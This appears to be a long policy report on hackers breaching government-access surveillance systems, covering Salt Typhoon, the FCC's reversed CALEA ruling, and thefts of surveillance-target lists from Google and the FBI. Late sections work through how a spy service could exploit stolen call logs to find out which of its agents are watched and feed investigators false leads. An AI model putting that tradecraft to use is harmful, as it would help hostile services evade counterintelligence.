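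Suppose the FBI suspects an employee of an American defence company of working for China. It gets an order under Title I of FISA and asks the employee's carrier to tap the phone. The number is now on the carrier's target list. If Chinese intelligence can read the list, it learns that the FBI has noticed its agent. It can tell the agent to stop, get the agent out of the country, or keep the phone in use and feed the FBI false information. The date of the order may help it work out what gave the agent away.

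A spy service that could read the wiretap lists of several large carriers could also learn which of its agents were not on them. It would then have some reason to think those agents were undetected, although the FBI might be watching them by other means.

Two people familiar with the case said the operation might have helped expose American plans to track down foreign agents, according to PhoneArena's *T-Mobile engineers caught Chinese hackers attacking its routers*. Digital Trends similarly reported that the hackers may have been able to spy on the government's efforts to watch Chinese threats, including FBI investigations. Lin, who runs a technology company, told the commission in April 2026 that Beijing seeks a "counterintelligence advantage at scale" and that its hackers stay in networks long enough to study "lawful-access interfaces", among other things. None of these accounts identifies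 an agent who escaped or an investigation that failed, though the government would have good reasons to keep such a case secret.

The access requirement is more directly responsible for this theft than for the others. A carrier cannot tap a phone without knowing which one, so any system that relies on carriers must give them part of the government's list of suspects. The problem predates CALEA, since police already needed the phone companies' help before 1994. But the law ensured that every carrier would have a system that could hold the list, on a network the government does not run.

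### Who was responsible

The United States blamed hackers affiliated with China from its first statement. The August 2025 advisory linked the operations to three Chinese companies: Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong Information Technology and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie Network Technology. The agencies say the companies supply products and services to Chinese intelligence, including units of the army and the Ministry of State Security. The US Treasury has sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe for its part in the intrusions. In October 2025, Simmons urged the Treasury to sanction the other two.

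China denies responsibility for the campaign. The public cannot fully check the accusation, because the agencies published detailed technical traces of the hackers' work but did not explain how they connected those traces to the companies. The case for Chinese responsibility is still much stronger than for the Juniper intrusion. Agencies from 13 countries signed the advisory, and the hackers had been active in at least five of them. Some of the agencies may have relied on American intelligence, but it would be surprising if all of them had.

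### The Chinese carriers' remaining equipment

*Stranger Pings* (House Select Committee on China, August 2026) raised the possibility that China's state-owned carriers had made such operations easier. Between 2019 and 2022 the FCC denied or revoked the authority of China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom to provide certain telecom services in the United States. The decisions limited what the companies could sell but did not require them to remove their equipment or cut their links to other networks.

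Defense One's *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* reports that the committee's investigators found at least 143 active China Mobile network assets in American facilities, ten active China Telecom sites in seven metropolitan areas, and China Unicom equipment in roughly ten data centres. Much of the control was abroad. One witness described China Mobile's American subsidiary as "basically a sales team", and its headquarters in Hong Kong approved orders for data centre space and network connections.

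The committee then looked for a connection with Salt Typhoon in internet routing records from four days in late September 2024. These records list the networks that data crosses to reach an address. A China Mobile network appeared at least 192 times in routes to 58 groups of addresses that CISA had linked to Salt Typhoon's servers. The committee argued that China Mobile had helped keep those servers reachable while American defenders were trying to shut them down.

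Insurance Journal (2026), carrying a Bloomberg story, reported that American carriers' connections to such infrastructure may have made the hacking campaign possible. The routing evidence shows only that China Mobile's network could carry traffic to the hackers' servers, not that it gave them a way into AT&T. A large international carrier will appear in routes to many servers, so the 192 appearances would be more informative alongside a comparable figure for servers unconnected to hacking. The committee said that the evidence did not definitively link the company to Salt Typhoon, and it did not allege that the American subsidiary's employees knew of the campaign.

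The committee also counted nearly 109,000 incidents between January 2018 and May 2025 in which networks linked to China or Hong Kong claimed American internet addresses without permission. Such a claim can divert traffic through the network that makes it. More than 4,200 involved networks that China Mobile controlled, and eight came in September 2024 from the network that appeared in the routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. The committee acknowledged that some incidents may have been mistakes, which are common in internet routing.

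China's embassy in Washington objected to the US "overstretching the concept of national security". In the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, *US Congress 'Salt Typhoon' report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence, Chinese experts say* (Chen, 2026) quoted experts who said that the accusations had no factual basis and reflected a misunderstanding of how global communications work. The objection about global communications has some force against the routing evidence but little against the findings about equipment, for which the committee had subpoenaed company records and interviewed employees under oath.

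The committee wants federal agencies to have authority over equipment left behind when a company loses its licence, and money to remove some of it. Marc Rogers, a telecom security specialist, agreed with many of its recommendations but told Defense One that replacing equipment more widely was economically unrealistic. He compared it to "bulldozing an entire city and building a new one".

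## Salt Typhoon: what regulators and carriers did afterwards

American law requires carriers to be able to tap their customers' phones, but sets few requirements for protecting the networks that contain the wiretap systems. In January 2025 the FCC tried to close this gap by ruling that CALEA, the wiretap law itself, requires carriers to secure their networks. Ten months later, under a new administration, it withdrew the ruling and relied instead on voluntary commitments from the industry.

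### The January 2025 ruling

Under section 105 of CALEA, a carrier "shall ensure" that only authorised wiretaps can start within its switching premises. This can be read as a check on the police. After Salt Typhoon, Jessica Rosenworcel, who chaired the FCC under President Biden, proposed a broader reading.

The commission adopted her proposal on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration. It reasoned that a carrier's duty to ensure that only authorised interceptions take place requires it to prevent unauthorised ones by anyone. Hackers have no court order, so a carrier that leaves its network open to them breaches that duty.

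The FCC thought carriers were unlikely to meet this duty without some basic precautions: limiting each employee's access to what the job requires, replacing default passwords, and requiring strong passwords and a second proof of identity at login. A carrier that did not fix known flaws would also appear to fall short. Salt Typhoon had exploited such lapses, including default passwords and old, unpatched flaws.

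The commission also had to explain why a sentence about switching premises should apply to a company's office computers. It argued that even a well-protected switch is vulnerable if the rest of the network is unsecured, because intruders can get in elsewhere and work their way across. The FBI's account of two of the victims supports this, since the hackers at both explored other parts of the network before moving to the wiretap system.

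The ruling took effect immediately, but it set out a general duty with examples rather than a standard an inspector could check. A separate set of proposed rules was to supply the detail and would have required carriers, broadcasters, cable systems, satellite companies and others to write and carry out cybersecurity plans. National Law Review's *FCC Responds to Cybersecurity Threats with CALEA Ruling* (2025) described CALEA as a "hook" the commission could use for further security rules.

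### The reversal

In February 2025 three trade associations representing mobile, cable and broadband companies (CTIA, NCTA and USTelecom) asked the FCC to rescind the ruling. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington privacy group, opposed them, arguing that Congress had not passed CALEA to excuse negligent security (EPIC, 2025). By then Brendan Carr, who had dissented in January, was the FCC's chairman. On 20 November the commission voted 2–1 to withdraw both the ruling and the proposed rules.

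The majority set out its reasons in the FCC's *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). Three of them were legal:

- Section 105 covers only interceptions "effected within its switching premises", and the January ruling had extended it to the whole network.
- Several federal appeals courts have held that "interception" means capturing a communication while it is being transmitted. Rules on passwords and logins also protect stored data, so they go beyond what section 105 covers.
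- The FCC can enforce CALEA only through rules that it has formally adopted. Enforcing the statute directly is a matter for the courts.

The first two objections are convincing for the bulk call records, which carriers keep in storage, often far from any switch, but less so for the wiretap systems. If an intruder can reach such a system through an ordinary router, the carrier cannot ensure that only lawful taps start unless it protects the router too. The third objection concerns procedure, and the FCC could have met it by inviting public comment and adopting rules.

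The majority also thought the ruling was bad policy. It considered the duty vague, and too rigid because it applied to every carrier regardless of size or risk. The trade associations, by contrast, called it "prescriptive" in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025). The duty could perhaps be called both vague and prescriptive, since it required carriers to prevent every unauthorised interception and came with a few examples.

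The commission preferred to cooperate with carriers, which had agreed to install security updates faster, review who could log in to what, close unnecessary outbound connections, search more actively for intruders and share what they learned. Carr said intelligence officials had told him in January that regulation would discourage companies from cooperating. The risk is real, because companies may disclose less about a break-in if the regulator can use what they disclose against them. Prevelakis and Spinellis made a similar objection to the fines in the Vodafone case.

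The evidence that cooperation was working came mostly from the industry. In its order, the FCC relied on a letter the trade associations had sent it in October to show that carriers had improved their networks. The FCC acknowledged that only "some" carriers had taken certain steps, and it described no checks of its own. It also conceded that the hackers had used publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, and that some of the flaws they targeted were still being exploited.

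Anna Gomez, the dissenting commissioner, called the arrangement "handshake agreements without teeth". In *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025), she pointed out that the majority had listed several security requirements carriers already faced. In her view, the list showed that the FCC accepted the need for requirements and that the existing ones had not addressed the weaknesses Salt Typhoon exploited. She argued that if the ruling was vague and rushed, the commission should have improved it through public comment. She had proposed a bipartisan process for this, but her colleagues had declined.

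Her legal argument is weaker. She quoted section 105 and concluded that it gives carriers a cybersecurity duty, but she did not explain why the words "within its switching premises" don't limit that duty.

### What carriers must still do

Several binding duties survived the reversal, though none is a general minimum standard for the security of phone networks.

| Source of the duty | What it requires | What it leaves open |
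|---|---|---|
| CALEA, section 105, and FCC rules | Only authorised taps can start in the switching premises; carriers supervise staff and keep secure records | Security of the rest of the network |
| CALEA, section 103, and FCC rules | Carriers protect other customers' communications, and information about the surveillance, when they carry out taps | Which technical measures to use |
| Securities rules | Public companies describe how they manage cyber risk and disclose serious incidents | Whether the security is any good |
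| Some state laws | Companies take reasonable care of customers' data | Protection of wiretap systems as such |
| FCC rules on submarine cables | Licensees write and follow a cybersecurity plan | Networks on land |

Section 103 may come closest to a duty to protect the target list, because it covers information about the government's surveillance. The FCC wrote that section into its own rules in 2006, so the objection that the agency cannot enforce the statute directly would not apply. However, the rules do not specify how carriers should protect the list.

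A 2022 law may also require carriers to report cyber incidents to CISA, which must write the detailed rules. In November 2025, CISA expected to finish them in May 2026. AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile say their practices are in line with NIST's cybersecurity framework, but the framework is voluntary and describes results, not how to achieve them.

Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who has pressed for stricter rules, did not think the January ruling had closed the gap even while it was in force. The government "still does not require U.S. phone companies to meet minimum cybersecurity standards", he wrote in a 2025 statement that his office published in *Wyden Places Hold on Top Cybersecurity Nominee*. The FCC does not appear to have adopted any such standard since.

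The United Kingdom, which also requires phone companies to carry out taps, had already imposed a general security duty on them through the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021. Companies must identify and reduce the risk of security compromises anywhere in their public networks. Regulations and a government code of practice describe the measures in detail, and the largest companies have the earliest deadlines. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover. Under the act, a lawful tap does not count as a compromise, but a hacker's use of the same equipment would. British carriers therefore know what the regulator expects before anything goes wrong, though meeting those expectations may not keep out a group as persistent as Salt Typhoon.

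### The report that CISA withheld

In June 2022, more than two years before Salt Typhoon became public, outside experts gave CISA a report it had commissioned on the security of American phone networks. They described the situation as "perilous", found "major structural vulnerabilities" and wrote that the networks "can be readily compromised from anywhere in the world", as Gallagher reported for Bloomberg in November 2026.

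Much of the 111-page report concerns SS7, the old signalling protocol. It also covers Diameter, which does a similar job in newer networks, according to EPIC. The experts considered the largest threat to be unlawfully obtained data combined with malicious access to American networks, according to a Politico passage that EPIC reproduced.

CTIA told Bloomberg that the report contains nothing new and that 4G and 5G networks do not use SS7, but phones on upgraded networks may still switch to SS7 for calls and texts (EPIC, 2024). In 2024 CTIA had already said that four American carriers had not detected anyone using SS7 or Diameter to track people inside the country since 2018. Kevin Briggs, a senior CISA official who had helped commission the report, said there had been recent attacks, according to 404 Media. Both may have been right, since a carrier can report only the attacks it detects.

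CISA showed the report to other agencies and to some members of Congress and their staff, but did not publish it. EPIC requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act in March 2024. DHS, CISA's parent department, refused to release any of the 111 pages (DHS, 2024). Its letter is dated 19 November 2024, six days after CISA and the FBI confirmed that Chinese hackers had stolen call records from several carriers.

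Wyden tried to force publication by blocking the nomination of Sean Plankey to lead CISA. In July 2025 the Senate passed the Telecom Cybersecurity Transparency Act, which would require the agency to release the report. CISA then said it intended to do so "with proper clearance", according to Communications Daily's *CISA Plans to Release 2022 Report on US Telecom Vulnerabilities* (2025). It had not done so by that November, when Wyden and Senator Mark Warner complained to the secretary of homeland security and the director of national intelligence, MeriTalk reported. EPIC, which had sued, obtained and published a redacted version on 19 November 2026, exactly two years after the refusal.

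CISA's legal argument was that the report was part of officials' private deliberations about policy. Wyden replied that it was a technical document that did not discuss policy options, according to The Record. Briggs told Bloomberg that his superiors had blocked publication because the report's criticism of carriers' security and its recommendation of more regulation would have damaged CISA's relations with the industry. If Briggs described the report correctly, it contained some policy advice, which would slightly strengthen CISA's legal argument but would not explain why the agency also withheld the technical findings.

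CISA also said it had not acted on the recommendations because the experts made technical claims without the information needed to verify them. That criticism may be fair, but the agency had commissioned the report and could presumably have asked for the missing information.

### Could publication have prevented the breach?

Wyden has argued that if CISA had published the report in 2022, Congress would have had "ample time" to impose cybersecurity standards on phone companies and prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks.

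The hackers used SS7, the best-known weakness in the report, for reconnaissance but not to break in, according to the former officials who spoke to Gallagher. The officials spoke anonymously, but their account fits the official findings about unpatched routers and stolen passwords. A law that dealt only with SS7 would have made reconnaissance harder without fixing the weaknesses the hackers used to break in.

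But Wyden was talking about cybersecurity standards in general, which could also have covered passwords and security updates. His claim depends on how quickly Congress could have passed a broad law and carriers could have complied. In December 2024 officials said the campaign had been under way for up to two years, so it may have begun only six months after CISA received the report. The FCC's extension of CALEA to broadband took more than three years from the first petition to the compliance deadline. In the UK, the first deadline for the largest companies came more than two years after the 2021 act. New American standards would probably have come too late to stop the first break-ins, though they might have helped carriers find the intruders sooner.

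The report probably would not have moved Congress to act either. The intelligence agencies had already warned publicly, in their 2021 threat assessment, that Chinese espionage had included breaking into telecom companies, as Jaffer (2025) reminded a Senate subcommittee in *Statement for the Record*. Wyden's staff had read the report by 2023. The breach itself then provided a far stronger argument for regulation than any expert report, yet Congress does not appear to have passed minimum standards in the two years since.

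Wyden's claim that publication would have given Congress time to prevent the breach is probably wrong. Publication might still have done some good, because customers and independent researchers could have pressured the carriers, and CTIA would have had to answer the findings in public.

After the report came out, Wyden called CISA's delay "totally inexcusable". Congress does not appear to have taken any further action on carriers' security since the November 2026 elections. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

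### Official advice to use encryption

In December 2024, officials could not say when the hackers would be out of the carriers' networks, so they advised people to encrypt their own calls and messages. EPIC called it unprecedented for the FBI to recommend that Americans switch from ordinary texting to end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

An intruder who copies an encrypted message from a router or a wiretap system gets unreadable data. Calls made through an encrypted app also leave the phone company with no record of the other person's number, although the app's provider may keep one. The advice to use encrypted apps would therefore have helped protect call records and political figures' calls and texts, two of the three kinds of data stolen. It would not have protected the third, the target lists, which carriers need to carry out taps.

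The same encryption defeats the FBI's own wiretaps. CALEA does not require a carrier to decrypt messages when it does not hold the key, so the more people follow the advice, the less police learn from the access the law guarantees them. The FBI has complained about this for years, and at the December briefing it chose its words more carefully than EPIC's summary suggests, recommending "responsibly managed" encryption, its term for encryption that a provider can undo under a court order.

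CISA did not make that reservation. Later in December it advised the senior officials and politicians whom Salt Typhoon was most likely to target to use only end-to-end encrypted communications, such as the messaging app Signal. End-to-end encryption leaves the provider no means of reading its customers' messages, whereas the FBI's preferred arrangement would require the provider to keep one, which hackers who got into its network could look for.

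## Stolen lists of surveillance targets: Google in 2009–10 and the FBI in 2026

In December 2009 Google found hackers in its corporate network. Former American officials later told the Washington Post that the hackers had reached a database of court orders for surveillance of Google's users. In February 2026 the FBI began investigating an intrusion into one of its systems, which held call metadata from court-authorised surveillance. Either intrusion could have told a foreign power which people the United States was watching, and China was suspected in both.

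The FBI has confirmed the 2026 breach but has not publicly named a culprit. Google confirmed the 2009 intrusion but not the loss of the surveillance orders. Almost all the evidence for that loss comes from anonymous officials.

### What Google disclosed

In *A new approach to China*, a blog post dated 12 January 2010, Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, announced that the company had detected a sophisticated attack from China in mid-December. He said the attackers had stolen intellectual property from Google and had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. The security firm McAfee named the campaign Operation Aurora. Schwartz (2013), in *Google Aurora Hack Was Chinese Counterespionage Operation*, put the number of targets at 34 or more, including the firewall maker Juniper.

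Drummond wrote that a main aim of the attackers was to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. Google believed they had largely failed. They appeared to have reached two accounts, where they saw subject lines and details such as the account's creation date, but not the messages. Google also found that outsiders had been reading the mail of dozens of other activists without breaking into Google, probably by tricking the activists or infecting their computers.

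Google said it would stop censoring its search results in China, even if that meant closing its business there, so most of the public discussion was about censorship and human rights. Drummond did not mention surveillance orders.

### The database of orders

More than three years later, Nakashima (2013) described the breach in *Chinese hackers who breached Google gained access to sensitive data*, citing current and former officials who had spoken to the Washington Post. According to the officials, the hackers had got in through spear phishing, in which an employee clicks a bogus link that downloads a malicious program, and had been inside for at least a year. While dealing with the breach, Google's technicians discovered that the hackers had also broken into a database with years of information on surveillance orders.

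The database covered thousands of orders that judges around the country had issued to let investigators monitor suspects' email. The most sensitive were classified orders under FISA, the foreign intelligence law. The hackers seemed to be looking for Chinese operatives under surveillance by American agencies. The officials did not know how much the hackers had found.

Google told the FBI soon after discovering the theft, and the bureau's director briefed President Obama. A months-long dispute followed. The FBI and the Justice Department wanted technical logs and other information about the breach, and at one point an FBI agent travelled to Google's headquarters to investigate. Google refused access because it had no guarantee about how far the investigation would go. Its worry was understandable, since it held the mail of millions of people, but the government probably had more to lose than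 Google from this part of the breach.

In its assessment, the FBI found no damage to national security. Among other things, it checked whether people under surveillance had switched to other means of communication. With that check, the FBI would notice if a spy service warned all its agents at once, but not if the service read the list and told its agents to carry on as before.

CALEA, the wiretap law for phone companies, exempts email, so it can't be why Google had the database. But Google had to obey court orders like any other company, and a company that carries out thousands of orders needs some record of them. It might not have needed to keep several years of those records where an intruder in its corporate network could reach them. A spy service could learn from even an expired order that one of its agents had once come under suspicion. Deleting expired orders or storing them offline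 would have left less to steal, though Google may have had legal reasons to keep them.

The security writer Bruce Schneier had made a stronger claim in 2010. As Schwartz recalled, Schneier said that Google had built a back door into Gmail to comply with search warrants, and that the hackers had used it to get into the activists' accounts. The hackers saw only a few details in those accounts, which would be consistent with a tool built to answer legal requests, but also with other routes. The officials who spoke to Nakashima gave a different account, in which the hackers had read a list of orders. None of them said that the hackers had used Google's compliance system to open anybody's mailbox. Schneier was therefore right to suspect the arrangements for government access, but his account of how the hackers used them remains unconfirmed.

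Google declined to comment on the Post's report, and so did the FBI.

### A similar search at Microsoft

David Aucsmith, who ran a Microsoft institute that works with governments, had described the same kind of search in April 2013, a month before the Post's story, at a conference Microsoft hosted near Washington. He said the company had found that its attackers were "looking for the accounts that we had lawful wiretap orders on", and called this "brilliant counterintelligence". He explained that a spy service that wanted to know whether the Americans had discovered its agents could try to break into the FBI, which he presumed was difficult, or into the companies that received the court orders.

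*'Aurora' Cyber Attackers Were Really Running Counter-Intelligence* (Corbin, 2013) first reported the speech. Aucsmith was talking about the hackers who had tried to get into Microsoft, and he said their motive had little to do with human rights. He did not dispute Google's description of the attack on its own systems.

After the speech drew attention, Microsoft denied that the campaign had compromised its servers. Aucsmith told the Post that his remarks were "not meant to cite any specific Microsoft analysis or findings", which is hard to reconcile with his original words, "What we found". But Microsoft was denying a successful break-in, and hackers could have searched for wiretap orders without finding any.

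Aucsmith spoke before the Post published its story, so he was not repeating it, but he may have heard the same theory from the same officials. Because he later backed away from his remarks, there is little independent evidence from Microsoft. The account of the theft from Google's database is better supported, since several officials described the theft and what followed in some detail. Headlines that called the whole campaign a counterespionage operation were overstated. The hackers also stole intellectual property and tried to read activists' mail, and one intelligence service could easily have had all three aims.

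### The FBI's own system

On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating abnormal log information on a system in its network. It told Congress on 4 March, in a notice that reporters obtained. According to an Associated Press story in Newsday, the FBI wrote that the system was unclassified but contained "returns from legal process", the data that companies send back in response to legal orders.

The returns included data from pen registers, which record the numbers a phone dials, and trap and trace devices, which record the numbers that call it. Investigators can also use them to log which websites a device visits. Neither tool records what anyone says. The system also held personal details of people under FBI investigation, so an intruder might have been able to match some numbers to names.

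The FBI called the intruders' techniques sophisticated. It told Congress that the intruders had used a commercial internet service provider's "vendor infrastructure" to exploit the bureau's network security controls. The vendor could be a company that supplies the internet provider, or the provider itself, as a supplier to the FBI.

Carriers that comply with CALEA have a route for delivering intercepted material to the agencies. CALEA's access requirement helped create the way in if the intruders used such a route, but not if they came through the bureau's ordinary internet connection. The FBI has not publicly explained which they used.

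In early March the White House met with officials from the FBI, the NSA and CISA about the breach. On 23 March senior Justice Department officials concluded that it was a "major incident" under the *Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (FISMA), according to TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). Congress learned of the decision about a week later. By then the FBI had opened a criminal investigation, as Bloomberg Law's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reported, and the Justice Department set up a working group on cybersecurity.

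The "major cyber incident" label is rare. Politico's *FBI declares suspected Chinese hack of US surveillance system a ‘major cyber incident’* (2026) quotes Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior official in the FBI's cyber division, who knew of no other breach of the bureau's own systems that had received it since at least 2020. Agencies can apply the label when a breach is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, public confidence or civil liberties, or when it compromises personal data. Politico wrote that the decision suggested the hackers had obtained large amounts of data, but reported that nobody had explained which finding led to it. A smaller loss of very sensitive personal data might have been enough to justify the label.

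The FBI's fullest public statement appears in Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers*. A spokesperson confirmed a major incident involving "anomalous activity on an unclassified network" and access "through a third party", and said the bureau had used all its technical capabilities to fix the problem. The spokesperson did not describe the data or say who was responsible.

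### What anonymous officials added

Two people who told Nextgov/FCW about the Justice Department's notice said the breach exposed targets' phone numbers. Their claim is credible because the FBI had already told Congress that the system held pen register results, which are mostly phone numbers. They did not say how many numbers the breach exposed or how long the intruders had been inside the system.

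The evidence against China also comes mostly from anonymous sources. The Wall Street Journal and Politico reported a suspected Chinese connection, and Fox News (2026) was told that China was responsible. Nextgov/FCW said it had not confirmed a definite link. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House homeland security committee, blamed China on the record when he spoke of its "continued targeting of U.S. government systems". But he offered no evidence, and his committee was still asking CISA about the scope of the intrusion.

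Some reports went further and suggested that Salt Typhoon was responsible. International Business Times UK's *Chinese Cyberattack on FBI Systems Reveals Sensitive Surveillance Processes in Ongoing Investigations* (2026) said the methods closely resembled that group's. The FBI had disclosed very little about the methods beyond the use of an internet provider's vendor, so there is little evidence for the comparison. No agency had formally attributed the breach by 2 April, and none appears to have done so since or to have published further findings about how it happened.

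Fox News also reported that the breach affected FBI systems in the Virgin Islands, not at headquarters. If those systems held only local cases, the loss could be fairly small. But if the intruders used them to reach a national database, we can infer little about the damage from their location.

### Which system it was

Accounts of the system's function vary. A source told CNN that the FBI used it to manage wiretap requests and FISA warrants, according to CyberInsider. In its notice to Congress, the FBI described only the data stored there. Even if the system only stored data, intruders could read the results of past and current surveillance. If it also managed warrants, they might see requests the bureau was still preparing, and perhaps alter them.

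The account from CNN's source is hard to reconcile with the FBI's description of the system as unclassified, because FISA orders are classified. The FBI may have used the unclassified system for only part of the process, or the source may have been describing a larger network that included the breached system.

Trade publications were more specific. ComplexDiscovery stated as fact that the intruders had breached DCS-3000, or Red Hook, a system in the FBI's Digital Collection System Network. SOFX's *FBI Wiretap Network Breach May Have Exposed China’s Own U.S. Spy Operations* (2026) named the same network and cited a congressional aide and two officials. Politico had also cited an aide and two officials, but it did not name the system. The identification may be a guess that spread from one publication to another. ComplexDiscovery said DCS-3000 processes pen register data, which fits, but neither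 the FBI nor the Justice Department has confirmed the name.

### The crime database and the AI hacking tool

In November 2026 somebody apparently broke into another FBI system, the National Crime Information Center. It is a database, not an interception system, and police forces across the country use it to look up fugitives, missing people, criminal histories and stolen property, according to MPR News' *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026). Greig (2026), in *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center*, cited anonymous sources who dated the attack to 19 November. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, declined to give details because the investigation was still open, according to Starks (2026), in *Patel mum on FBI crime info database hack, citing ongoing investigation*. In December some officials and experts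 told the New York Times that hackers tied to China had probably attacked the database with Artex, an AI tool that automates much of the work of a break-in. Officials also linked Artex to breaches at the CIA and the Agriculture Department. Constantin (2026), in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, explains that a Chinese engineer had released the tool that summer for defence, and that it typically launches many attacks on known flaws its targets have not fixed. The Times could not establish how serious the breaches were. China routinely denies such accusations, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). Nobody has publicly connected these attacks with the February breach of the surveillance system.

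### How a spy service can use a stolen list

A spy service knows which phone numbers and email addresses its agents, couriers and handlers use, so it can start by searching the stolen records for them. In a database like Google's, a match means a court has authorised surveillance of the account. Pen register results are harder to interpret because they include both the monitored phone and every number it called or that called it. An agent who appears only in someone else's call log may not have attracted the FBI's attention.

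As with a list stolen from a carrier, the service can then warn its agents, withdraw them or use them to feed the FBI false information. But if several monitored people vanish or change their phones in the same week, the FBI will suspect that someone has stolen its list. A careful service would therefore withdraw its most valuable agents, preferably with an innocent excuse, and might leave the others exposed.

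An intelligence service can mislead the FBI through an agent it leaves in place, but the method depends on what the FBI is collecting. If the FBI is reading the agent's email, the agent can write false messages for it to find. A pen register doesn't capture what is said, so the agent has to mislead investigators through the pattern of calls. For example, the agent could start phoning an innocent colleague late at night, in the hope that the FBI would waste months investigating the colleague.

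Phone numbers alone can reveal a good deal about an investigation. Suppose an intelligence service steals the call logs of three monitored phones. It looks up one number, which belongs to a dentist, and recognises the other two as those of a courier it employs and an engineer who sells it secrets. The service now knows that the courier and the engineer are under surveillance.

| Monitored phone | First call in the stolen log | Contact with the courier |
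|---|---|---|
| Courier | 10 January | – |
| Engineer | 3 March | One call, 20 February |
| Dentist | 3 March | One call, 22 February |

The first call in each log shows roughly when the monitoring began. The FBI was apparently watching the courier first, and began watching the engineer only after the courier had phoned him. It began watching the dentist on the same day as the engineer, so it was probably checking everyone the courier had called. The service can conclude that the FBI may have no other reason to suspect the engineer. The service might then keep him working, provided he never speaks to the courier again, and search the weeks before 10 January for the mistake that exposed the courier.

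Real logs would be messier, and the service could be wrong. The FBI might have had another reason to suspect the engineer, or might have been watching him for months in ways these records don't show. A service that trusted the stolen list too much could keep an agent in place until his arrest.

Other stolen data would help it fill the gaps. Customer records taken from phone companies, as in the Salt Typhoon intrusions, could link numbers to names. In September 2026 a criminal group, ShinyHunters, claimed to have stolen data on almost all FBI agents. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stolen FBI data reveals employees’ roles in intelligence and surveillance*, found that the data included analysts who worked on China, Russia and electronic surveillance. Sherman (2026), in *The FBI Data Breach Is a Counterintelligence Disaster*, considered such data highly valuable to a foreign adversary. A service that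 bought or stole a copy could search the call logs for the investigators' numbers and perhaps identify the people who were talking to them.

The courts hold much of the same information. Bloomberg Law's *Foreign Actor's Hack of Court System Risks Law Enforcement Data* (August 2025) reported that a foreign adversary had gained access to sealed records, including those of espionage cases, in at least three federal circuits. Legal experts warned that the records could identify people cooperating with investigators as well as the targets. A spy service that cannot get into the FBI or the phone company may therefore still find its agents' names in the files of the court that approved the surveillance.

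## What the cases have in common, and whether secure government access is possible

The table compares six cases in which outsiders hijacked an arrangement for government access or stole the records it produced. The forged police requests count as one case. Several entries rest on press reports or anonymous officials.

| Case | Way in | Did a law require the access? | What the intruders got | Time undetected | How it came to light | Evidence of who did it |
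|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vodafone Greece, 2004–05 | Rogue code in telephone exchanges, loaded by unknown means | No; the tapping function came with an upgrade | Calls and metadata of about 100 people | About 7 months | A faulty update blocked text messages | Fairly strong for a link to the US embassy, weaker for who ran it |
| Google, found in 2009 | Bogus link sent to an employee | No, but Google had to obey court orders | Reportedly, a database of surveillance orders | About 6 months by the usual dating; anonymous officials said at least a year | Google detected the wider attack | Moderate: Google said the attack came from China |
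| Juniper, 2012–15 | Altered source code | No | A means of decrypting VPN traffic | More than 3 years | Juniper found the code | Moderate: press reports name a Chinese group |
| Forged police requests, 2021–26 | Stolen police email accounts | Not for emergency requests | Customers' personal details | Varies; some companies never find out | Often a later investigation | Strong in a few prosecutions, otherwise poor |
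| Salt Typhoon, found in 2024 | Old router flaws and stolen passwords | Yes for wiretap systems, no for the rest | Wiretap information, call records, some calls and texts | Up to 2 years | First clue not public | Strong: agencies of 13 countries |
| FBI, 2026 | An internet provider's vendor | Unclear | Reportedly, surveillance targets' phone numbers | Unknown | Abnormal log entries | Weak: mostly anonymous sources |

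The durations are rough. For Athens, the table counts from August 2004, when the intruders installed their code. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) gives ten months, perhaps because it counts from the preparations in June.

Salt Typhoon is the only case in which intruders clearly reached a system that the law required. In the other cases, the access came with a standard product, may have been added at a customer's request, or existed because of the ordinary duty to answer court orders.

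No public account describes anyone catching an intruder by comparing the taps in a network with those a court had authorised, although interception standards rely heavily on that check. A fault in the Athens intruders' own update exposed them. The FBI did better in 2026 when it noticed odd log entries, but it has not said how long the intruders had been in the system.

In three of the cases (Google, the carriers and the FBI), the intruders reached information about whom the government was watching. The forged requests differ from the other cases in almost every respect. The forgers wanted home addresses to use for extortion, one was 14 years old, and they didn't exploit any software flaw.

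### The case against built-in access

In 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, and the British prime minister, David Cameron, were asking for laws requiring companies to provide encrypted data under a warrant. Fifteen computer scientists and security specialists replied in *Keys under doormats*. They objected that officials had never described a system that anyone could examine, and that every design the group could think of would make communications much less secure. They did not object to lawful surveillance itself.

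Part of their argument concerns complexity. Key escrow is a simple way to give the police access to encrypted messages. An app encrypts each message with a fresh key, then locks that key so that only the recipient can open it. The app also locks a second copy of the key for an agency that holds a master key. When the police have a warrant, the agency opens the second copy and they read the message.

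The second copy undoes two protections that good apps have. The first is forward secrecy. The two phones agree on a temporary key and delete it after use, so a thief who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. Under escrow, whoever steals the master key can read every message recorded since the scheme began. The second protection is authentication. Apps commonly use the same temporary key to prove that a message is genuine, so anyone who recovers it in time can forge messages as well as read them.

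Escrow also concentrates value in the master key, which is worth more than any single secret it protects. Security engineers normally keep such a key offline or split it among several people. But Abelson and colleagues point out that police want data quickly, which makes both precautions impractical.

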